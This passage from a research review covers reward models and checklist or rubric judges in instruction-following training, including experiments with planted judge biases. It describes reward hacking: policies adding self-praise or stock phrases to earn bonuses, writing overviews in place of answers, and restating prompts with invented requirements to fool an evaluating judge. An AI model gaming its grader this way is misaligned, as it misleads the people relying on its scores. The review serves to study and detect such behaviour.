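- The same AI judge giving a single overall score from 0 to 100.
- The same AI judge working through a checklist written for the particular prompt, with some help from programs.

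The judge in the last three was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger relative of the policy.

The runs were not perfectly matched, because each used only the 40% of pairs that its own scorer separated most clearly and so trained on a different subset of the prompts. The checklist run also measured separation by the largest gap on any single item, while the reward-model runs used the gap in total score. In a side experiment with checklists, switching between these two measures made almost no difference when 40% of pairs were kept.

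### From an instruction to a score

A checklist is a set of yes/no questions about an answer, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?". The researchers tried two ways of writing them. In the *direct* method, a language model reads the instruction and lists its requirements. In the *candidate-based* method, four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, some of them badly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads the answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions and preferred the candidate-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The main training run used candidate-based checklists for 130,000 instructions.

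To grade an answer, the judge scores it from 0 to 100 on each item. It does this 25 times, and the system takes the mean. Language models are unreliable at counting letters or spotting required keywords, so for some items another prompt asks a model to write a short checking program. That prompt tells the model to write code only if the code will check the requirement exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the system averages this with the judge's score. The final score is a weighted mean over the items:

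S(x, y) = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

One WildChat prompt asks for a sentence with "dense". Its checklist asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). Both the program and the judge should give a fluent sentence that leaves the word out 0 on the first item. If it gets 96 on the second, its score is 75 × 96 / 175, or about 41, while a fluent sentence containing the word would get about 97. In the notation used earlier, the checklist explicitly sets the weight a on each constraint, and style affects the score only to the extent that an item mentions it or the judge lets it influence the scores for other items.

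The researchers report scores for two answers to this prompt, both good sentences that contain the word. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, and the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Both answers comply, so the gap between Skywork's scores can't reflect adherence. Such a pair could still enter the Skywork run's training set, and the policy would then learn from whatever in the wording earned the higher score. The checklist run's filter would probably have dropped the pair.

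The single-score judge failed differently. It gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled string with fragments of several languages, so the policy could learn nothing from that pair. The checking program also passed the garbled string, but the checklist judge gave it 0. These few hand-picked cases show how the scorers can fail, but not how often.

### Results for each scorer

The AlpacaEval column measures general appeal, as the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4's answers. The other columns measure how well the model followed constraints. For IFEval, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which an answer met every constraint, under the strict and loose scoring rules explained below. InFoBench and FollowBench also include requirements that no program can check, and they use AI judges for those. The FollowBench columns cover two of its constraint categories,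 content and format.

| Scorer | AlpacaEval wins | IFEval strict | IFEval loose | InFoBench | FollowBench content | FollowBench format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 44.8 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 52.8 | 62.7 |
| ArmoRM | 37.6 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
| AI judge, UltraFeedback | 33.7 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | – | – |
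| AI judge, single score | 28.8 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | – | – |
| AI judge with checklists | 36.2 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 66.4 | 64.0 |

(The study does not break FollowBench down by category for the two AI-judge runs without checklists. Its overall FollowBench table has rows for them, but three of the five main scores are identical in both rows, and UltraFeedback's average doesn't match its own entries. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer to leave those rows out.)

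Training on Skywork's preferences raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points but lowered strict IFEval accuracy by 4.5 points and adherence to content constraints by 7.2. The checklist run gained only 2.7 points on AlpacaEval, but its strict IFEval accuracy held steady and its content score rose by 6.4. On AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, Skywork's gain shrinks to 5.3 points (36.2 to 41.5), which suggests that longer answers accounted for part of the raw gain.

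Skywork's reward probably doesn't explain the whole drop on IFEval, because every other run except the checklist one also lost strict accuracy, by 2.3 to 3.6 points. The researchers trained one more copy only to imitate answers written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with no reward or preference pairs, and its strict accuracy fell to 64.1%, the lowest of all. So further training on these prompts seems to undo some of the model's earlier instruction training, perhaps because ordinary conversations contain few constraints of the kind IFEval checks. The study doesn't include a run with randomly chosen winners, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from the further training itself.

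Comparing the trained copies with each other gives better evidence about the reward. The copies trained with Skywork and with the checklist shared a starting point, prompt pool and training method, and their strict accuracy on IFEval differed by 4.6 points, or about 25 of its 541 prompts. The researchers note that their models showed "moderate variance on IFEval", and the tables have no error bars. The reward is still the most likely cause, since little else varied, but repeating the training with several random seeds could easily change the size of the gap.

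The FollowBench figures are based on fewer answers. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 test items, so Skywork's drop from 60.0 to 52.8 is nine answers. That drop alone could be chance, but the 17-answer gap between Skywork and checklists is harder to dismiss. The same reasoning gives 150 format items, so Skywork's gain there, from 60.0 to 62.7, is four answers.

That gain in format and the rise on InFoBench, from 78.1 to 82.0, both count against the simple claim that Skywork's preferences teach a model to ignore constraints. All of the InFoBench improvement came from the harder half of the benchmark. The results across FollowBench's five difficulty levels don't fit the claim either, since Skywork's copy lost 7.8 points on the easiest level and gained 2.1 on the hardest. On InFoBench, longer answers may have met more of the requirements, as with the planning briefs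 in the previous section. But then results on content constraints, which mostly ask an answer to cover something specific, should have improved too, and they got worse.

The single-score judge used nearly the same prompt as the one for scoring checklist items, which includes an instruction to consider whether the answer satisfies the specific requests and avoids excess. The strict accuracy of the policy trained with this judge still fell to 68.9%. Including instruction following in the judge's criteria therefore did not give it enough weight to prevent the decline.

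The type of checklist also mattered. The copy trained with direct checklists ended at 69.5% strict accuracy, about the same as the runs without checklists, although it did well on InFoBench (84.3). The researchers suggest that the candidate-based checklists may have helped because they were more detailed and objective, or because the starting model had already learned whatever could be read directly from the prompt.

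### Loose and strict scoring

The two IFEval columns give a clue to how Skywork's copy broke its constraints. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed the benchmark, presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, around 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check. They noticed that an exact check sometimes fails an answer for trivial reasons. For example, if the user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model bolds that sentence, the asterisks around it prevent an exact match.

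They therefore added a loose score, which is based on eight versions of each answer. These are the original and the versions produced by every combination of three edits, which are removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line (to skip closings like "Hope it helps."). The answer passes if any version does, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. The gap between the two scores is the share of prompts on which an answer passes only after an edit.

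The gap between the loose and strict scores was 2.5 points, or about 14 prompts, for the starting model, and 7.8 points, or about 42 prompts, after training on Skywork's preferences. The strict score fell, while the loose score rose slightly, from 75.0 to 75.8. In aggregate, then, the whole loss comes from answers that pass once some markup or the first or last line is removed. This is what one would expect if the policy had learned to add bold type, friendly introductions and closing remarks, all of which a reward model might score highly. It would be a mild form of overshoot, since the response would still contain the requested answer.

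This is an inference from two totals, because the checklist study doesn't report which edit made which answers pass. The gap could also have another cause. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can pass an answer that broke its instructions, because deleting a line may bring an over-long answer under its word limit. A "line" can be a whole paragraph, so the answer may have been well over the limit. The extra 28 prompts could therefore be wrapped answers, answers that were too long, or a mixture. Running the benchmark's program with one edit at a time would separate them.

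The gap also grew in three runs besides Skywork's, to 4.7 points with the checklist, 4.1 with the single-score judge and 3.6 with ArmoRM, but hardly changed with UltraFeedback (2.4). In the checklist run both scores rose, the loose one by more, so that policy may also have added some wrapping text while getting better at the constraints themselves.

### Why RewardBench gave a different ranking

Training on Skywork's labels taught the model to follow instructions less well than training on the checklists did, even though Skywork scored higher on RewardBench's Chat Hard category. RewardBench measures how often a scorer gives the better of two answers the higher score, and Chat Hard includes misleading pairs from LLMBar. Skywork was right 89.9% of the time, the checklist method 80.7%, and ArmoRM 76.8%. A developer choosing by these scores before training would probably have picked Skywork.

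Differences between the checklists may explain part of the reversal. The researchers wrote the RewardBench checklists without seeing other models' answers, so the 80.7% score wasn't measured with the better ones used to train the policy. But this can't explain Skywork's results.

A later benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), helps explain them by testing the same Skywork model on two skills that Chat Hard doesn't separate. In the Focus test, one answer addresses the prompt and three address a slightly altered version of it, much as in LLMBar. Skywork picked the right answer 93.2% of the time. In the Precise Instruction Following test, all four answers address the prompt, but only one meets an added condition such as "Answer without the letter u". Programs checked the condition, and the researchers confirmed by hand that meeting it hadn't made the answer worse.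 Skywork scored 40.3% on this test, where guessing would give 25%.

So Skywork detects when an answer belongs to a different question, but often misses when an answer to the right question breaks a condition. In the DPO runs, both answers in a pair came from the same competent model responding to the same prompt. Few of them would have answered a different question, so detecting that would seldom have helped, and Skywork's weakness with conditions would have mattered whenever the prompt had any. This fits the training results, although WildChat prompts rarely contain conditions as artificial as those in Malik and colleagues' test.

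In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that a reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it is given. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. One used only pairs of answers written by the policy, and another used only a standard dataset of other models' answers.

| Training data | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
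|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Standard dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The second reward model would rank far higher on a benchmark built from other models' answers, but it was less accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Candidate-based checklists may have had an advantage for the same reason. Their items came from mistakes in answers by small Qwen models, including the 7-billion-parameter one, so they were likely to cover mistakes that the policy made.

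The main result in the paper concerns how far apart the scores are. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a reward model that gives the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 is perfectly accurate. Methods such as PPO and GRPO, however, learn from the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

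Var[r] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time increases tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, but experiments with ordinary models gave consistent results. With the reward scales equalised, a perfectly accurate reward whose scores the researchers had squeezed together improved a policy more slowly than less accurate rewards with wider gaps between scores. With longer training, an inaccurate reward stops improving the policy and can make it worse.

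Carried over to instructions, this suggests how a reward model might look sound on a benchmark and still neglect adherence in training. It could rank obedient answers first when everything else is equal, but only by a sliver, while separating answers much more widely by length or tone. Razin and colleagues did not test this case. It also can't explain the checklist study, because DPO only uses the information about which answer won. (Large gaps do have some influence there, since they decide which 40% of pairs survive the filter.)

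Benchmark scores predict results better when a reward model is used to choose among answers than when it is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of the picks, although less so for IFEval. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Apart from the weakest scorers, reward models with quite different scores produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply, however, when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies after training.

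A mismatch between model families may have added to Skywork's problems, but it doesn't explain why checklists did better than UltraFeedback and the single-score judge. Skywork was built on Google's Gemma and ArmoRM on Meta's Llama, while the policy and the checklist judge were both Qwen models. But the UltraFeedback and single-score runs used the same Qwen judge as the checklists, and strict accuracy fell in both.

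### Satisfying the list without doing the task

In early experiments with checklists, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer. A list of requirements could reward this kind of task substitution. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper with a twist at the end. A lenient judge might tick every item for the response "This story follows a lighthouse keeper and ends with an unexpected twist" because it mentions everything on the list.

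The researchers responded by adding the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires an answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the situation. They describe this *universal requirement* as a precaution against reward hacking and took the idea from earlier work with a similar problem. They don't report how often the overviews appeared before or after the change, or the results of a full run without the added item, so how well it works is unknown.

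The method gave mixed results when the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and first trained it to imitate WildChat answers. Adding DPO with checklists then raised strict IFEval accuracy from 33.5% to 35.9% but lowered the FollowBench average from 55.8 to 51.7. Grading was also slow, taking 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Sampling three judge scores per item instead of 25 cut that to 32 hours and did not clearly lower scores on IFEval or InFoBench, but it made the gains on FollowBench less consistent, with the largest effect on content constraints.

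*OpenRubrics* (2025), from a second group, lists the released checklist model's published InFoBench score of 84.1 with 81.5 in brackets beside it, apparently from the group's own test. If so, the checklist model loses its lead over the Skywork and ArmoRM copies on that benchmark. The paper's IFEval figures are identical to the published ones, so they add no independent evidence on strict accuracy.

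### Online training with rubrics

The checklist study used DPO on a fixed set of answers. In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new ones, so it has more chances to find and exploit flaws in its reward. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly using GRPO and calling the checklist a *rubric*.

The closest counterpart is *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Georgia Tech. They trained Qwen2.5-32B against several rewards, including a newer version of Skywork's reward model. Their own method rewrites vague prompts into specific scenarios so that a rubric has something definite to check. In the table, *AdvancedIF* (2025) scores instruction following with rubrics, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult user requests.

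| Reward | IFEval | AdvancedIF | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 82.2 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-V2 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 25.8 |
| Skywork-V2 with length penalty | 79.6 | 83.1 | 71.4 |
| Rubrics, original prompts | 80.4 | 81.2 | 68.6 |
| Rubrics, rewritten prompts | 82.3 | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| Programs checking constraints | 89.4 | 81.7 | 63.8 |

The reward-model runs repeat the odd split from the DPO study, with scores falling on constraints checked by a program and rising slightly on the rubric-based benchmark. They also provide direct evidence of overshoot, because answers grew so quickly that they exceeded the benchmarks' length limits even with a length penalty. Some of the loss on IFEval may therefore come from answers that were cut off before they could finish as instructed.

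Rubrics reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With rewritten prompts, IFEval accuracy ended 1.7 points below the starting model's, even though the rubrics gave their highest weight to constraints stated in the prompt. Only the reward from checking programs raised IFEval accuracy, and that run did worse on Arena-Hard.

Other online experiments had better results. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO and a rubric-based reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as in the checklist study. The trained model scored 76.2% on strict IFEval accuracy and 79.3% on loose accuracy, compared with 72.5% and 75.0% for the untrained model in the checklist study. The gap between strict and loose accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the untrained model, so a rubric-based reward doesn't have to widen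 it much. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also reports large IFEval gains for another 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B. Its reward used generated checklists and an AI judge, with no checking programs.

These experiments differ in too many ways to show why IFEval scores rose in some and fell in others. The training prompts may be one reason. *Soft-SVeRL* used prompts with annotated constraints, so the policy could practise on the kind of condition that IFEval tests, even though the reward did not use the annotations. Zhang, Feng and colleagues started from ordinary user conversations. The judge's instructions also matter. *Skill-RM* (2026) varied how a judge used checklists and program checks in GRPO training, and the results depended on both the evidence the judge had and what it was told to do with that evidence.

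Some newer studies emphasise measures that can't show whether training improved a model's ability to follow constraints. In *RubricArmor* (2026), GRPO with generated rubrics on 2,000 WildChat prompts raised AlpacaEval win rates for all three policies tested, whichever method wrote the rubrics. But in the checklist study, the copy trained with Skywork's feedback had the largest AlpacaEval gain of its group and the lowest strict IFEval accuracy of any copy trained on preferences.

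## Training against a judge with a known, planted bias

The scorers in the checklist study differed in many ways, so a loss of adherence was hard to trace to any one preference. Researchers can avoid this by planting a preference themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for this called CHERRL. On each dataset, its training runs share a model, a set of prompts and a judge, and differ only in a bonus for one known feature.

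### The planted bonus

An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Another judge looks only for the planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it and b = 0 if not. The reward is

J_biased = J_clean + α · b

with α = 0.5 in the main runs. An answer that the clean judge scores at 0.6 therefore earns 1.1 if it has the feature, more than a perfect answer without it. In the earlier notation, the bonus belongs to q. The reward isn't adherence-blind, because the rubric covers the instructions, but an answer can break some of them and still come out ahead.

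This score is "clean" only in that it contains no planted bonus. It still reflects any preferences the judge already had. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The researchers planted four features:

- **Words:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other.
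- **Format:** a fixed layout in three parts.
- **Tone:** blessing phrases, which in practice meant polite or reassuring closings.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

They tried each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with constraints) and HealthBench (medical questions). They used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

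Six of the eight settings produced reward hacking, in which the full reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the policy never adopted the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers. Under GRPO, a bonus has no effect until some answer earns it. If a feature appeared once in 1,000 answers and each group had eight answers, fewer than 1% of groups would contain it.

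### When the policy finds the bonus

The researchers use two signals to date the onset of hacking. The first is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. Each answer's gap is either 0 or 0.5, so an average of 0.10 means one answer in five received the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, which they count with fixed text patterns. The onset is the earliest step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The onset defined this way marks when a feature has become common, whether or not the clean score has fallen.

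Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, the researchers looked at whether each feature tended to appear in good answers or bad ones before hacking began. Let B be the event that an answer has the feature and T the event that it succeeds at the task, meaning a clean score above 0.5. The *odds ratio* is

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and failed answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in failed ones. For example, if 10% of failed answers praised themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of successful ones did.

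| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

Within each dataset, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. The proposed explanation is that rewarding success also makes the features that often accompany it more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often, whereas for features that accompany failure, the lower clean score offsets part of the bonus.

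The evidence for this is thin, though. With three settings per dataset, chance alone would put both datasets in perfect order one time in 36. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature was initially. The researchers use that to explain the two settings without hacking, and it could explain the late onsets too. They also measured the ratio over the first 60 steps, close to the earliest onsets. If a feature and the success rate were both already rising by then, pooling those steps would raise the ratio.

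The researchers repeated two settings, format on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench, with the bonus α changed to 0.3 and 1.0. Comparing the two settings doesn't support their conclusion that the link between odds ratio and onset holds at every α. At 0.3, format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal appears at 1.0, and at all three values of α if the ratio covers only the first 30 steps. The comparison may be unfair because the settings come from different datasets, but these are the only settings they repeated.

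The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 316 to 262 for format and from 133 to 70 for words. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Why the format spread slowly

In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct, where the share of answers with the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whichever α the researchers used. The planted phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

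Wang and colleagues argue that the layout is harder for a small model to produce. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with words, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the layout. The pace hardly changed with the size of the bonus, which fits this explanation, because a larger reward doesn't help a model that can't yet produce the rewarded feature.

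Another possible explanation is that the policy had to learn when it could use the three-part layout without violating the constraints already in the VerInstruct prompts. The layout will sometimes conflict with those constraints, whereas an extra word rarely does. With only one slow run, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The cost in adherence

The researchers then tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, on Arena-Hard (where an AI judge compares answers) and on WritingBench, which covers writing tasks.

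| Training | IFBench, strict | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score slightly. Training with any of the three bonuses left the policy worse at following constraints than before training, even though the rubric still rewarded it for following them. The bonus is the only planned difference between the runs, so this comparison is much closer to a controlled test of the reward than the one between Skywork and checklists.

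The scores all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 300, so the clean policy passed 100, the words and format policies 82 each, and the self-praise policy 71. The standard error of the difference between two policies' scores is a little under 4 points if the runs are treated as independent samples. The self-praise policy scored 9.7 points below the clean policy, which is well over twice the standard error, while the 6-point losses for the other two are less certain. The researchers report one score per condition, with no repeats from other random seeds.

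Their results don't show how the answers failed. A sentence of self-praise at the end could break a word limit or a required ending even if the rest of the answer followed instructions as well as before. Or the policy could have stopped following constraints because the bonus for self-praise made up for missing them. IFEval's loose score would help distinguish these explanations, since it ignores the last line, but the researchers report only strict scores for IFBench.

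On HealthBench, the bonus for self-praise again lowered the score the most. The clean policy scored 47.4, and those trained with bonuses for words, tone and self-praise scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. Only the self-praise policy fell below the starting model's 42.8.

### What another AI judge can miss

Compared with clean training, the Arena-Hard score rose by 1 point with the bonus for words and by 2 points with the bonus for self-praise, and fell only with the format bonus. A developer who looked only at this score would have picked the self-praise policy, which met the fewest constraints.

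Wang and colleagues suggest that the planted features appeal to the judge used in Arena-Hard. Claiming to be thorough may raise an answer's score with that judge about as much as the answer's lower quality reduces it. The judge also picks the better answer overall, so a broken constraint is one consideration among many, and the judge may miss it entirely. Differences of a point or two around a score of 10 could also be noise. Some general scores did fall. WritingBench scores dropped under all three bonuses, and in the HealthBench runs the self-praise policy scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, against 10.6 for clean training.

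A policy can even get the judge to grade answers against requirements the user never set. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy that did very well on a newer version of Arena-Hard after training against a judge that reasons before comparing two answers. Its answers restated the user's instruction with extra requirements and then met them. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the competing answer for missing them. This form of task substitution raises a score meant to measure helpfulness.

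Even in a very simple experiment, the choice of judge can affect whether an evaluation detects damage. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 answers that scored highly despite an injected bias, such as padding. A judge based on GPT-4o gave the resulting model 8.46 out of 10, compared with 8.86 for a model trained on clean answers. JudgeLM, another judge, gave the two models 8.57 and 8.51 respectively, so its scores showed no harm from the biased answers.

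### How artificial is the experiment?

CHERRL's bonus equals half the quality scale and is all-or-nothing. A real judge's preference is usually weaker, varies with the answer and is mixed with other preferences. The tests at α = 0.3 show that a smaller bonus can still lead to hacking, but no run used a lower value. The main experiments also used only one small policy, and a larger one might find a bonus sooner, or get it while still meeting the constraints.

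The planted features don't include length, although Wang and colleagues mention it as a known bias of AI judges. No run rewarded answers for departing from the instructions; adherence fell as a side effect of pursuing something else. To test overshoot and task substitution directly, researchers would have to give the bonus to responses that exceed a stated limit or answer a related question instead of the one asked.

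### Finding the onset without seeing the bonus

In ordinary training, developers have no separate clean score to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector that works from the prompts, rubrics, answers, training steps and overall scores a developer would have. The detector is a language model agent with tools for reading answers and running its own analyses. In its successful searches, it compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

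Over the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by 120 steps in total. The slow format run accounts for 82 of those, though its estimate of step 383 was still within the range of plausible onsets. On the other five runs the average error was under 8 steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by 198 steps in total when it ran on the same underlying model, and by 269 to 420 with Anthropic's own models. A simpler monitor that read a fixed sample of answers and their reasoning, one step at a time, missed three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

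The detector identified when the behaviour began more accurately than what the behaviour was. For the HealthBench run with the planted phrase, it reported that responses were getting longer, though it cited the "feel free" closings as evidence. One version of the detector described self-praise on HealthBench as a formatting template. The evaluation left out runs without hacking, so it did not measure the false alarm rate, which a developer would need to know before halting a costly training run based on the detector's output.

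Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, the gap tracked the verdicts of a panel of stronger judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When the training judge was weak, the gap stopped shrinking at about the same time as the panel's scores stopped improving, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

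### Planting a bias in preference data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had planted preferences before CHERRL, but one stage earlier in the process, in the data used to train a reward model. They removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs of the same kind for each format. A model with no bias toward the format would pick the formatted answer half of the time.

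| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the bold version | Picks the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such an effect because nothing else in the filtered data bears on the format, and the two answers in each planted pair differ only in format.

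Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train policies. Llama 3 8B Instruct already tended to use bold type and lists, and DPO made it use them more, even when the reward model was trained only on filtered data. Starting from a less biased model, they compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with PPO and with iterative DPO, which generates new answers in each round. Both methods that used new answers increased the formatting more. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

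The study measured how often policies used a format, but not whether they would stop when told to. It shows a bias passing from data to reward model to policy, while CHERRL starts with the reward and tracks its effect on whether constraints are broken. No experiment here follows a bias all the way from data to broken constraints.

Ordinary reward models had such preferences without anyone planting them. ArmoRM, one of the scorers in the checklist study, scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs. But training on its preferences only slightly widened the gap between loose and strict IFEval scores, which suggests that a strong preference in matched pairs doesn't necessarily have a large effect on training.

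Deleting every pair with bold type or lists worked poorly because it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Separating format from quality during training, as ODIN does for length, worked better. The best version reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

### Errors that nobody planted

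Mahmoud and colleagues used a design similar to CHERRL's, but with judges' natural errors instead of a planted bias. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, changing only the judge that checked answers against the rubric. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

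At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the credits newly awarded for individual criteria the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other kept improving. A weak judge's ordinary mistakes are therefore enough for a policy to start exploiting it, even without a planted bonus of 0.5.

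Many of those mistakes concern adherence. In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In others, the answer was on the right topic but never made the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

Even a better judge couldn't compensate for what the rubrics left out. When other AI judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the copy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The trained copy's answers were more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate. Most rubric criteria tested whether an answer included something, which favours longer answers, as in MA-Bench.

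### Choosing and combining judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on medical questions with five different judges and the same rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The judges differed far more in their effect on length. On a sample of HealthBench prompts, 4% of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters before training, compared with 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B.

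The GPT-OSS-120B policy scored 0.322 when its answers could run to 8,192 tokens. On the sample, where the researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Its gains therefore depended on room for long answers. The prompts set no length limit, so the policy broke no constraint, but it would be poorly suited to obeying one. The result is also a reason to be wary of choosing a judge by accuracy, because GPT-OSS-120B was the judge that agreed so well with the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

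Averaging the scores of two judges didn't help. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 together gave 0.307, between their separate results (0.296 and 0.338). Liu and colleagues did better by filtering out answers on which the judges disagreed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of the total. They replaced the reward for each such answer with its group's average, so the answer provided no training signal for GRPO, and the score rose to 0.347. Their best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with the same filter and more weight on the more confident rating.

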